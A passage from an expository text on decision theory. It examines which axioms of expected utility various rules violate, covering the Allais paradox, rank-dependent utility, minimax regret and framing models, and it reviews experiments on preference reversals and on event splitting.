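- L: 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- M: 0.11² + 0² = 0.0121
- N: 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02

So the rule prefers K to L and N to M. Expected utility maximization with the same utilities would choose L (1.09 against 1) and N (0.20 against 0.11).

If p is the chance that a gamble gives at least a certain outcome, p² is the chance that two independent draws from it both do. The rule therefore values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws. This is cautious, but the preferences are complete and transitive because every gamble gets a single number, and raising a payoff never lowers a gamble's value because w is increasing.

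Squared weights can't explain every common violation of independence. Fishburn reports an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which 80% of 95 people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. When both probabilities were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Under squared weights, dividing both probabilities by four divides both values by 16, so the preference stays the same. The function w(p) = (p + p²)/2 does produce the reversal, even if utility is just the amount of money. In the first choice, the $3,000 option has a value of 3,000 and the $4,000 option 2,880. In the second, the values are about 469 and 480.

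### The sure-thing argument and Buchak's defence

Savage's *sure-thing principle*, his version of cancellation, rules out the Allais choices. K and L pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only tickets 1 to 11 should matter to the choice between them. The same goes for M and N. On tickets 1 to 11, K pays the same as M, and L pays the same as N, so anyone who prefers K to L should prefer M to N. Savage initially made the Allais choices, but changed his mind after laying out the tickets in this way.

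Fishburn describes a related argument for independence, in which each gamble has two stages. In M and N, the first stage carries an 89% chance of ending with nothing. Otherwise, the person chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. In K and L, the first stage carries an 89% chance of ending with $1 million, and the remaining choice is the same. According to the argument, a person who prefers one of the remaining options should prefer it in both cases.

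Allais replied that splitting a gamble into stages destroys features that belong to it as a whole. There are also endless ways to split the same gamble, and different splits can lead people to opposite preferences. Fishburn finds independence attractive if the payoffs really come about in two stages, but not if the gambles are separate and each depends on its own events.

*Risk and Rationality* (2013), by the philosopher Lara Buchak, gives the fullest defence of rank-dependent preferences as rational. In expected utility theory, beliefs determine the probabilities and desires determine the utilities. Buchak argues that a rational person also has to decide how much weight to give to the worse and better possibilities when pursuing an aim. Two people can agree on how likely and how good each outcome is, yet disagree about whether to accept a small chance of a very bad result for a good chance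 of a better one. Buchak represents this attitude by the function w, which she calls a risk function.

On this view, the sure-thing argument goes wrong by considering the tickets separately, because a guarantee depends on all of them together. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under K and L, but with K they complete a guarantee of $1 million, which L gives up. Neither M nor N guarantees anything, so choosing N over M gives up much less security. Someone who cares about guarantees therefore has a reason to treat the two choices differently.

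A more serious difficulty appears when information arrives in stages. Suppose the rank-dependent agent owns L. They prefer K, so they pay a small fee to swap. Then they learn whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, K gives them $1 million for certain, worth 1, while L gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so they pay another fee to swap back to L. If the ticket is 12 or higher, they keep K, which pays the same as L, but they have lost the first fee. In both cases, they would have been better off keeping L from the start.

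An agent can avoid this loss by sticking to the original plan and keeping K, or by foreseeing the second swap and not paying for the first. Critics object that the first response requires people to act against their current preferences, and the second makes them give up an option they prefer because they can't trust themselves to keep it. The argument depends on the assumption that after learning something, a rational person should evaluate the remaining possibilities as if the others had never existed. That assumption is questionable on Buchak's view, where the value of a gamble is more than the sum of the values of its parts. Invariance doesn't settle the dispute, because waiting for the ticket to be drawn and knowing that it is between 1 and 11 are different situations, not two descriptions of the same one.

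### Dominance

Suppose an agent multiplies each payoff by the square root of its probability and adds up the results. A certain $100 is worth 100. An even chance of $99 or $98 is worth

√0.5 × 99 + √0.5 × 98 ≈ 0.707 × 197 ≈ 139.3.

So the agent prefers the gamble, though it always pays less than $100. They would pay $27 to make the swap, leaving them with $72 or $71.

This preference is not a framing effect, provided that the agent first combines equal payoffs. Without that step, the agent would value a certain $99 at 99 but "$99 on heads and $99 on tails" at 140. With it, the agent treats all descriptions of a gamble alike and still prefers the dominated option. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, violations of invariance and dominance tended to occur together, but this rule violates only dominance.

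This happens because the weights on $99 and $98 add up to more than 1, but dividing each weight by the total doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent must choose between an even chance of $100 or nothing and a gamble that pays $99 with probability 1/4, $98 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The $100 gamble is now worth 50. The other gamble has weights of √0.25 = 0.5 on $99, 0.5 on $98 and √0.5 ≈ 0.707 on nothing, so it is worth (49.5 + 49)/1.707 ≈ 57.7, and the agent again prefers the worse gamble.

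Fishburn reports a more general result, that rules that transform each probability separately must either leave the probabilities unchanged or violate simple forms of dominance. To see why, suppose a rule adds up weighted payoffs, where t(p) is the weight on a payoff with probability p and t(1) = 1. Take a gamble that pays $100 with probability q + r and nothing otherwise, and replace the $100 with two slightly smaller payoffs, with probabilities q and r. Dominance requires that this not raise the gamble's value, however small the reduction, so t(q) + t(r) can't exceed t(q + r). Using two slightly larger payoffs shows that it can't be less either. The weights must therefore add up as probabilities do, which for non-negative weights means t(p) = p.

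Rank-dependent utility avoids this result because its weights depend on an outcome's rank as well as its probability, and always add up to 1. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory, which transforms each probability separately, deals with the problem by assuming that people discard dominated options before they evaluate the rest.

Hardly anyone defends violating dominance. Even Allais, who rejected independence, accepted a version of dominance for gambles over money, and Fishburn considers dominance much better justified than independence. The argument for dominance is that the person would have more money by taking the $100, whichever way the coin lands. But this argument relies on the assumptions that more money is better and that an option that is better in every state is better overall. An agent can choose the same way under every description of a problem without accepting either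 assumption.

### Menu-independence

*Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing without probabilities. An option's regret in a state is the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the payoff that the option gives. The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose there are two states, and write each option as its payoff in each:

| Option | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with all three |
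| --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | 5 | 12 |
| (4, 5) | 6 | 7 |
| (0, 12) | not available | 10 |

With only (10, 0) and (4, 5) available, the best payoffs are 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. Choosing (10, 0) risks a regret of 5 in state 2, while choosing (4, 5) risks a regret of 6 in state 1, so the agent picks (10, 0). If we add (0, 12), the best payoff in state 2 rises to 12. The largest regret is now 12 for (10, 0), 7 for (4, 5) and 10 for (0, 12), so the agent switches to (4, 5), which violates menu-independence.

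Critics object that adding (0, 12) doesn't change the other options' payoffs, and that an adviser could steer the agent by adding options the agent would never take. A defender can answer that adding (0, 12) changes how much the agent stands to lose by choosing wrongly. If missing out on 12 matters, then turning down (0, 12) counts against choosing (10, 0). The two sides disagree about whether forgone payoffs are relevant to a choice, but both can accept that the wording is irrelevant.

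Minimax regret can also produce cycles. In the table of utilities for regret theory, the agent would choose X over Y because the largest regret is 1 for X and 2 for Y. For the same reason, they would choose Y over Z and Z over X. But the rule satisfies cancellation. If all the options have the same utility in some state, none of them has any regret there, so that state can't affect the choice.

### Completeness

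An agent can have several utility functions and prefer one option to another only if all of them rank the first higher. In an example from Fishburn that fits this rule, a member of a planning board thinks $200,000 is the right budget for a playground. She prefers $191,000 to $190,000, and $205,000 to $206,000. But she has no preference between $191,000 and $206,000, or between $190,000 and $205,000.

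These preferences result if she can't decide how bad overspending is compared with underspending. Suppose one of her utility functions treats them as equally bad, and the other treats each dollar of overspending as three times as bad. A budget of $205,000 is worse than the ideal by 5 units on the first function and 15 on the second, while $190,000 is worse by 10 on both, so the functions rank the two budgets in opposite orders. She isn't indifferent between them either. She prefers $191,000 to $190,000, so if she were indifferent between $190,000 and $205,000, transitivity would require her to prefer $191,000 to $205,000. But the functions also rank those two budgets in opposite orders.

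Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of expected utility theory does not require completeness. As Fishburn explains, there is still a utility function that assigns a higher expected utility to one gamble than another whenever the first is preferred, but a gamble can have higher expected utility without being preferred. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, holds that people's departures from utility maximisation often make intuitive sense.

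A variant of the money pump applies to incomplete preferences. The board member might swap a budget of $191,000 for one of $205,000, since she prefers neither, and then swap $205,000 for $190,000 for the same reason, leaving her with a budget she considers worse than her first. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. Her decision about $190,000 would then depend on what she had been offered before, which some theorists find objectionable. Without that policy, the pump works only if she is willing to swap whenever she has no preference. Requiring her to rank every pair of budgets would also prevent it, but invariance requires neither the ranking nor the policy.

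### Continuity

A *lexical* rule considers one goal first and uses another only to break ties. Suppose an agent always takes the gamble with the lowest chance of death, and compares average payoffs only when the chances of death are equal. The agent prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death. But a mixture of $2 and death is worse than $1 if it carries any chance of death. So no mixture is exactly as good as $1, which violates continuity.

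Fishburn gives a less drastic example. Someone can take $10,000,000 for certain, or toss a coin repeatedly and win $10,000,020 if the first head comes before the nth toss, and nothing otherwise. When n is 31, the chance of winning nothing is about one in a billion. Anyone who prefers the certain sum for every n also violates continuity.

Many theorists regard continuity as a technical convenience more than a requirement of rationality. Much of expected utility theory still holds without it, since the lexical agent can use an ordered list of expected utilities instead of a single one. The practical objection is that nearly every choice slightly changes the chance of death, so a person who followed the lexical rule would never cross a road to pick up $10 and would almost never compare payoffs at all.

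### The rules compared

All of the rules in this table are invariant. A dash means that the property doesn't apply, because the rule uses no probabilities.

| Rule | Complete | Transitive | Independence | Continuity | Dominance | Menu-independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Most probable winner | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
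| Rank-dependent utility, w(p) = p² | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Square-root weights | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Minimax regret | yes | no | — | — | yes, in pairs | no |
| Agreement of several utility functions | no | yes | yes | weaker form only | yes | depends on how it picks among unranked options |
| Lexical rule | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any rule for gambles that has a yes in each of the first four columns maximises expected utility. Every other rule for gambles fails at least one of those four conditions, and the lexical rule fails only continuity.

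The most-probable-winner rule breaks menu-independence because its preferences over A, B and C form a cycle. Whichever gamble an agent picks from all three, the rule prefers one of the others when only those two are available. The rule also breaks independence. It prefers A to B, but this preference reverses when each is mixed in equal parts with C. Comparing the mixtures gives four equally likely pairings. A against B favours the mixture containing A, while A against C and C against B each favour the mixture containing B by the same margin. C against C favours neither. The mixture containing B is therefore more likely to win.

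## Coherent preferences that still depend on the description

Most of the rules in the last table are invariant but break at least one coherence property. Conversely, an agent can maximise expected utility under every description of a problem and still change its answer when the description changes.

### How a longer list can change beliefs

People often judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, car mechanics judged how likely a certain part was to be the reason a car wouldn't start. Their answers depended on whether the question listed the part's subcomponents.

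Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, build a model of choice around this effect. They compare two health insurance contracts. One has a $500 deductible for surgery. The other lists $500 for a laminotomy, which is a back operation, and $500 for other surgeries. The cover is the same, but a consumer who had never thought about laminotomies might pay more for the second contract. The model has four steps:

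1. A description divides the possible states of the world into *cells*, which are events that don't overlap and together cover every state.
2. Each cell E has a *support*, ν(E), which is a non-negative number that doesn't depend on the other cells.
3. The agent's probability for a cell is its support divided by the total support of all the cells in the description: ν(E₁) / (ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)) for the first of n cells.
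4. The agent ranks options by expected utility, using these probabilities and the same utility function under every description.

An agent might give "illness" support 0.3 and "health" support 0.7. These add up to 1, so the probability of illness is 0.30. If the description replaces "illness" with "malaria" and "typhoid", the only two illnesses the agent could catch, each with support 0.2, the total support is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.1. The probability of illness then rises to 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36, and the probability of health falls from 0.70 to 0.64, although its support hasn't changed.

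This can change a decision. A policy that pays $1,000 in case of illness is worth $300 on average when it is described as covering "illness", and about $364 when it is described as covering "malaria and typhoid". If the premium is $330, an agent that cares only about average payoffs turns down the policy under the first description and buys it under the second. But under either description alone, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy independence, continuity and dominance.

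Detail can also lower a probability. If malaria and typhoid had support 0.1 each, listing them would reduce the probability of illness to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. In Ahn and Ergin's example, a car owner who knows little about engines might buy more warranty cover when the contract doesn't list the parts, because she overestimates how many unknown parts could fail.

In an extreme case, every cell has the same support. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert reasoned this way about two tosses of a fair coin. He listed three possibilities: a head on the first toss, a head only on the second, and no head. Treating them as equally likely, he put the chance of at least one head at 2/3. If he had split the first possibility into head–head and head–tail, the same reasoning would have given the correct answer, 3/4.

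New information can't explain every case in which a longer list changes an agent's mind, though it may explain the case of laminotomies. Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that the probability people gave to Sunday being the hottest day of the coming week depended on whether they thought of the other six days separately or as a single event. Presumably they already knew what the other six days were, so thinking of them separately gave them no new information.

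### Expected utility in every frame, plus invariance

The framing effect vanishes if support is *additive*, meaning that an event's support equals the sum of its parts' support. If malaria and typhoid have support 0.15 each, total support stays at 1 and the probability of illness stays at 0.30. With additive support, every description has the same total, so an event's probability can't depend on how finely the description divides the states.

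Ahn and Ergin also give a condition called *partition independence*, which requires that an agent who prefers one option to another under one description also does so under any other description detailed enough to express both. They show that an agent satisfies this condition, and the standard expected-utility axioms under each description, if and only if a single utility function and a single probability function determine its preferences under all descriptions.

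They omit the proof as straightforward, but an example shows the main idea. The axioms give the agent a probability function for each description. Suppose the probability of illness is 0.30 under one description and 0.36 under another. The agent chooses between a bet that pays a prize if illness occurs and a lottery ticket with a known 0.33 chance of the same prize. It would choose the ticket under the first description and the bet under the second, which violates partition independence. The same argument works for any difference in probability. The utility functions must also match, because the agent's ranking of lottery tickets can't depend on the description either.

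So if an agent maximises expected utility under each description, invariance can combine these local rules into one global rule, with one utility function and one probability function. Neither condition is enough alone. The agent with non-additive support maximises expected utility under each description but has no single probability of illness. An agent with additive support could use rank-dependent utility with w(p) = p². It would value the $1,000 policy at 0.3² × $1,000 = $90 however the contract listed the illnesses, but it would still violate independence.

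The result also covers only descriptions of the states. Descriptions of the outcomes, for example as gains rather than final wealth, need a separate invariance condition.

### Cycles between frames

An agent that is coherent within each frame can become incoherent when the options themselves determine the frame. Suppose that the agent with non-additive support can have one of three things:

- a plain policy that pays $1,000 for illness
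- an itemised policy that pays $1,000 for malaria and $990 for typhoid
- $330 in cash

Suppose also that the agent compares any two options under the least detailed description that can express both. Comparing the plain policy with the cash requires only "illness" and "health", so the policy is worth $300 and the agent prefers the cash. Comparing the itemised policy with the cash requires separate entries for malaria and typhoid. The itemised policy is then worth (0.2 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $990)/1.1, or about $362, and the agent prefers it to the cash. Comparing the two policies also requires separate entries. The plain policy is then worth about $364, so the agent prefers it to the itemised policy. The agent therefore prefers cash to the plain policy, the plain policy to the itemised policy, and the itemised policy to cash.

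Ahn and Ergin prove that if an agent satisfies the expected-utility axioms under every possible description, then ruling out cycles of this kind also rules out framing effects. A coherence condition that applies across frames can therefore replace invariance in the argument for a single rule. Savage's sure-thing principle is too weak for this, however, because the agent in the example satisfies it even across frames.

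According to Kopylov (2015), in *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models*, the property that fails depends on what determines the frame. If the pair of options determines it, as above, transitivity fails. If each option has its own frame, dominance fails instead. The agent would then value the plain policy at $300 and the itemised policy at $362, although the itemised policy never pays more and pays $10 less for typhoid.

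A person might show the cycle only if the choices came in a certain order. Someone who has read the itemised policy can't easily forget about malaria and typhoid, so if they later compared the plain policy with the cash, they might value the policy at $364 and take it.

### Preferences between texts

Ahn and Ergin take the possible states as given and let descriptions divide them in different ways. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start with texts and construct the states afterwards. Their options are short programs of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a statement and a and b are actions or further programs. The agent also has a *theory*, which is a set of statements it takes to be true.

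They apply this to the lung-cancer problem. Let t₁ state the survival figures for both treatments, and t₂ the mortality figures. In the survival frame, the agent compares "if t₁ then surgery else a" with "if t₁ then radiation else a", where a is any other action. In the mortality frame, t₂ replaces t₁. If the agent's theory includes the fact that "90 live" is equivalent to "10 die", and so on for the other figures, the agent must make the same choice in both frames. Otherwise, it may choose surgery in one and radiation in the other.

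Such an agent can still maximise expected utility. The main axiom is a version of cancellation that compares two equally long lists of programs. Suppose that in every circumstance the agent's theory allows, the two lists lead to the same actions the same number of times. Then the agent can't consider each program in the first list at least as good as its counterpart in the second, and at least one strictly better. For example, applying the axiom to the lists A, B, C and B, C, A rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Blume and colleagues prove that complete preferences satisfy the axiom if and only if there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function for which the agent maximises expected utility.

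Two states, each with probability ½, are enough for the lung-cancer problem. In the first, t₁ is true and t₂ is false, and in the second, the reverse holds. Surgery has utility 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while radiation has utility 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In the survival frame, the two programs differ only in the first state, so surgery's expected utility is higher by ½. In the mortality frame, they differ only in the second state, so radiation's expected utility is higher by ½. Neither state is arithmetically possible, but the agent's theory doesn't exclude them.

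The axiom also implies that the agent is indifferent between any two programs that are equivalent under its own theory, though not between all those the experimenter considers equivalent. Blume and colleagues conclude that framing effects and an expected-utility representation are "independent once one is free to choose a state space". They extend the framework to agents who don't recognise that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", so an expected-utility representation doesn't require paraphrase invariance.

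With this freedom, an expected-utility representation tells us much less about the agent. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski about decision problems with finitely many states and outcomes. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy a form of dominance, we can always embed the problem in another one where the agent maximises expected utility. They argue, fairly, that framing experiments jointly test whether people maximise expected utility and whether they understand the question as the experimenter does. But the agent above is coherent only because its states include some where 90 patients in 100 survive and it is false that 10 die. If we allow only arithmetically possible states, t₁ and t₂ are true in the same states, and no utility function can explain both choices.

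### Preference reversals

It can be hard to tell from people's responses whether their preferences are intransitive or depend on how someone asks for them. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. One of their pairs consisted of

- a safe bet that wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1
- a long shot that wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50

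*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reports results for imaginary bets. People chose between a safe bet and a long shot, each worth about $3.85 on average, and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In 42.5% of cases, they chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher. In 3.1%, they did the opposite.

Suppose someone prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, but chooses the safe bet. If the prices are accurate, the person is indifferent between the long shot and $5, and between the safe bet and $3. Since they prefer $5 to $3, transitivity requires them to prefer the long shot. So either their preferences are intransitive, as regret theory allows, or the prices don't reflect the preferences that govern their choices. The second possibility violates *procedure invariance*, which requires that preferences come out the same whichever method we use to elicit them.

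Framing invariance doesn't imply procedure invariance. "Which bet would you rather play?" and "What is the lowest price you would accept?" are different problems, because the answer to the first is a bet and the answer to the second is an amount of money. A policy could answer each question the same way however it is worded, and still show the reversal by choosing one bet and setting a higher price on the other.

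David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics, but the reversals persisted when they paid people according to their answers. Participants named a minimum selling price for a bet and then received a random offer. They sold the bet for the amount offered if it was at least their price, and otherwise played the bet. An expected-utility maximiser does best by naming the bet's true value. But naming a price amounts to choosing a gamble over offers and the bet itself, so a third possible explanation for the reversals is that some people violate independence and might do better by naming a different price.

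Random error is a fourth possible explanation. Braga argues that error alone could produce some reversals in both directions, so the asymmetry between them is what needs explaining. In Grether and Plott's experiment with payment, 26.4% of all responses were reversals of the usual kind and 8.4% were the opposite. But people put the higher price on the long shot far more often than on the safe bet. When they priced the long shot higher, they had chosen the safe bet 32% of the time. When they priced the safe bet higher, they had chosen the long shot 46% of the time. Measured by these rates, the usual asymmetry disappears.

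Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated intransitivity from mispricing by adding a fixed sum of cash, X. Participants chose between the two bets, priced each bet, and chose between each bet and X. Prices affected payment only by determining which bet a participant ranked higher and would therefore play. This removed the incentive for someone who violated independence to misstate a price.

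The revealing cases are reversals in which X fell between the two prices. With prices of $5 and $3, for instance, X might be $4. The choices involving X then show what went wrong:

| Long shot or X? | Safe bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of these reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long shot | X | Intransitive choices | 10% |
| X | X | Long shot overpriced | 66% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet underpriced | 6% |
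| X | Safe bet | Both mispriced | 18% |

In the first row, the prices agree with the choices involving cash, but the three choices form a cycle. In the other rows, at least one price conflicts with a direct choice. For example, a person who prices the long shot at $5 and then takes $4 instead of it has overpriced it. About 90% of these reversals violated procedure invariance, and most involved too high a price for the long shot. The other 10%, in the first row, may overstate how many people had intransitive preferences, because a single careless choice can also create an apparent cycle.

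Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by *scale compatibility*. Prices and payoffs are both amounts of money, so people give more weight to a bet's payoffs when they price it than when they choose between bets. The long shot has the larger prize, so the extra weight raises its price more.

Similar discrepancies occur without gambles. In an Israeli study that Braga describes, one road-safety programme would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% preferred the more expensive programme. Others saw the same table with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% preferred the more expensive one.

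Luce (1990) points out in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments* that preference reversals are no reason to give up transitivity if stated prices don't match the indifferences people show in their choices. But decision analysts rely heavily on stated prices, so he thinks that in that case they would need a separate theory of what those prices measure.

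## Stronger invariance: treating equivalent gambles alike

Two gambles can look different and still offer the same chances of the same prizes. An agent that ignores only differences in wording may treat such gambles differently. The more of these differences an agent ignores, the more its choices must agree with each other.

### Six equivalences

The list below runs from the weakest equivalence to the strongest. At each step, the agent ignores a new kind of difference as well as all the earlier ones.

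1. *Wording.* "A 50% chance of $100" is the same as "$100 with probability one half".
2. *Order and labels of options.* It doesn't matter which gamble comes first or which one has the label "A".
3. *Splitting and merging events.* "$100 on tickets 1–50" is the same as "$100 on tickets 1–20 and $100 on tickets 21–50".
4. *Order of chance events.* If a prize requires heads on a coin and a six on a die, it doesn't matter which comes first.
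5. *Same probability distribution.* $100 on heads is the same as $100 on tails, if the coin is fair.
6. *Reduction.* A 50% chance of a ticket that has a 50% chance of $100 is the same as a 25% chance of $100.

From the third step onwards, the agent treats equivalent gambles as substitutes, so it must be indifferent between them. If it strictly preferred X to an equivalent gamble Y, swapping X and Y in that choice would require it to strictly prefer Y to X as well, which is a contradiction.

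Ignoring wording and labels rules out no pattern of preferences, as the cyclic policy for choosing flats showed. The other equivalences do rule out some patterns, though mostly when combined with further premises.

### Splitting, merging and dominance

Psychologists use the name *coalescing* for the assumption that merging events with the same prize makes no difference. Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, tested it on 3,440 people. One of the choices was between these gambles:

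- I pays $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.05
- J pays $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.10

I gives a better chance of winning at least $96 and of winning at least $14. For every other amount, its chance of paying at least that much is as good as J's or better. Decision theorists say that I *stochastically dominates* J. Yet in choices like this one, people took the dominated gamble 64.3% of the time. The figure fell to 12.2% when Birnbaum split the same gambles so that their probabilities matched line by line:

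| Probability | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | $96 | $96 |
| 0.05 | $96 | $90 |
| 0.05 | $14 | $12 |
| 0.05 | $12 | $12 |

An agent that respects coalescing, transitivity and line-by-line dominance can't choose J, because it is indifferent between the two forms of I, prefers I to J in the split form, and is indifferent between the two forms of J. Since most people chose correctly in the split form, coalescing is the most likely of the three premises to have failed.

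Birnbaum had published a prediction of this result in 1997, before anyone tested it. In his model each listed branch attracts attention, so splitting the branch with the best prize makes a gamble more attractive, and splitting the branch with the worst prize makes it less so. Both gambles can be built from a simpler one that pays $96 with probability 0.90 and $12 otherwise. Splitting the $96 branch and lowering one piece to $90 gives gamble J. Splitting the $12 branch and raising one piece to $14 gives gamble I.

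Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in 1986, when 58% of 124 people chose a dominated gamble. They thought people compared the gambles colour by colour because the marbles that determined the prizes had matching colours in both, although the numbers of marbles differed. But their two versions of the problem also differed in how they split the events. Birnbaum varied the colours and the splitting separately in a group of 157 students, and found that splitting had a large effect while colour had little. With merged events, 74.6% of choices violated dominance when the colours matched and 74.1% when they didn't. With split events, the figures were 14.6% and 16.6%. Replacing the text with pie charts or lists of tickets also made little difference.

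Coalescing alone doesn't guarantee that an agent respects dominance. The agent with square-root weights merged equal payoffs before evaluating each gamble, and it still preferred an even chance of $99 or $98 to a certain $100.

### Equal distributions and the regret cycle

Regret theory compares options state by state, so it can distinguish acts that offer the same chances of the same prizes. Take three equally likely states and three acts, with payoffs in units of utility:

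| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| T | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent squares each difference, keeps its sign, and adds up the results. R minus S is −1, −1 and 2, which gives −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, so the agent prefers R to S. S minus T is −1, 2 and −1, and T minus R is 2, −1 and −1. Both of these also give 2, so the agent prefers S to T and T to R as well.

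All three acts pay 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. An agent that treats equal distributions alike is indifferent among them, so it can't have this cycle.

Suppose the agent ignores only the names of the states, which are equally likely. This slightly weaker equivalence has a very different effect, because it rules out every strict ranking of the three acts but leaves both cycles possible. If we rename state 2 as state 1, state 3 as state 2, and state 1 as state 3, R turns into S, S into T, and T into R. The choice between R and S becomes the choice between S and T, and renaming again makes it the choice between T and R. An agent that prefers R to S must therefore prefer S to T and T to R, which is a cycle. If it prefers S to R, the cycle runs the other way, and if it is indifferent between R and S, it is indifferent in all three choices.

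Within regret theory, treating equal distributions alike settles the whole rule. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, gives the theory in a more general form, with a function Φ(x, y) in place of Q(u(x) − u(y)). This function is the advantage of getting x when the other option would have given y, and Φ(y, x) = −Φ(x, y). As before, the agent weights the advantages by the probabilities of the states and adds them up. For any prizes x, y and z, the acts (x, y, z) and (y, z, x) have the same distribution over three equally likely states. Indifference between them requires

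Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z) + Φ(z, x) = 0, or Φ(x, z) = Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z).

Let u(x) = Φ(x, 0). Then Φ(x, y) = Φ(x, 0) + Φ(0, y) = u(x) − u(y), which turns the rule into expected utility. Regret theorists assume instead that Φ(x, z) is greater than Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z) whenever x > y > z. They call this *regret aversion*, and it contradicts the equation.

This argument depends on regret theory's additive form, which includes a version of cancellation. Other rules can treat equal distributions alike and still differ greatly from expected utility. For example, the most-probable-winner rule with independent draws uses only the two distributions, yet it produces cycles.

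### Do people's cycles come from regret or from splitting?

Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden looked for regret cycles in a series of experiments. In one version, the options were a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. Regret aversion allows a person to prefer the £8 gamble to the £18 gamble, the certain £4 to the £8 gamble, and the £18 gamble to the certain £4, but it doesn't allow the opposite cycle.

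In the original displays, the £8 prize occupied two columns when the alternative was the £18 gamble, but only one when the alternative was the certain £4. If a split prize looks more attractive, the display could have produced the cycle without regret. Starmer and Sugden reran the test with the same split in every choice. Humphrey reports that 12.2% of people had the predicted cycle and 2.2% had the opposite one with the original display. With equal splits, the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%. That suggests splitting wasn't responsible, but different people saw the two displays, and Humphrey argued that one group may have been more averse to risk.

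He therefore gave all the versions to the same 80 people. The predicted cycle appeared in 7.5% to 17.5% of them, depending on the prizes and the display, and the opposite cycle in at most 2.5%. Making the splits of the middle prize equal reduced the predicted cycle from 17.5% to 7.5% for one set of prizes and from 17.5% to 10% for another, but for the £18, £8 and £4 options the cycle rose slightly, from 13.8% to 16.3%. Splitting clearly affected one individual choice. When the display split the £14 prize in two, 18 people switched from a certain £7 to a 60% chance of £14, and only 3 switched the other way. Splitting still explains only part of the cycling, and Humphrey concludes that regret and framing effects together fit the data best.

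Birnbaum and Schmidt found almost no repeated cycles, using gambles described by probabilities alone. Their participants had no shared states to compare column by column, which may have removed the opportunity for regret. But their test was also stricter than Humphrey's, because it counted only the cycles that a person repeated.

### Reduction plus compound independence

Reduction does more than exclude regret cycles, because it links gambles to the gambles that they contain. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studied preferences over lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Write (A, p; C) for a lottery that gives a ticket for A with probability p and a ticket for C otherwise. *Compound independence* requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers (A, p; C) to (B, p; C). Together with reduction, it implies ordinary independence:

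1. If the agent prefers A to B, compound independence requires it to prefer (A, p; C) to (B, p; C).
2. By reduction, it is indifferent between (A, p; C) and pA + (1 − p)C, and between (B, p; C) and pB + (1 − p)C.
3. By transitivity, it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C.

If the agent's preferences are also complete and continuous, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then gives expected utility.

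Either premise alone is compatible with the Allais choices. Suppose an agent ranks one-stage gambles by rank-dependent utility. It can satisfy reduction by converting every two-stage gamble into final probabilities before evaluating it. Or it can satisfy compound independence by replacing each second-stage gamble with the certain sum it considers equally good, then evaluating the resulting one-stage gamble. Both methods rank one-stage gambles identically, so both can produce the Allais choices.

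Compound independence is close to a dominance principle, since under it a gamble improves when one of its prizes does, even if that prize is another gamble. *Revisiting independence and stochastic dominance for compound lotteries* (Zimper 2008) shows that, if reduction holds, independence and respect for stochastic dominance are equivalent when both apply to compound lotteries.

Theories of the Allais choices differ in which premise they give up:

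- Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, applied to final probabilities, keep reduction and give up compound independence.
- Rank-dependent utility applied one stage at a time keeps compound independence and gives up reduction.
- Birnbaum's attention model gives up coalescing. Reduction as usually stated therefore fails too, because it involves multiplying probabilities along each branch and then merging branches that have the same prize.
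- Regret theory gives up the principle that equal distributions are equivalent, as well as transitivity.

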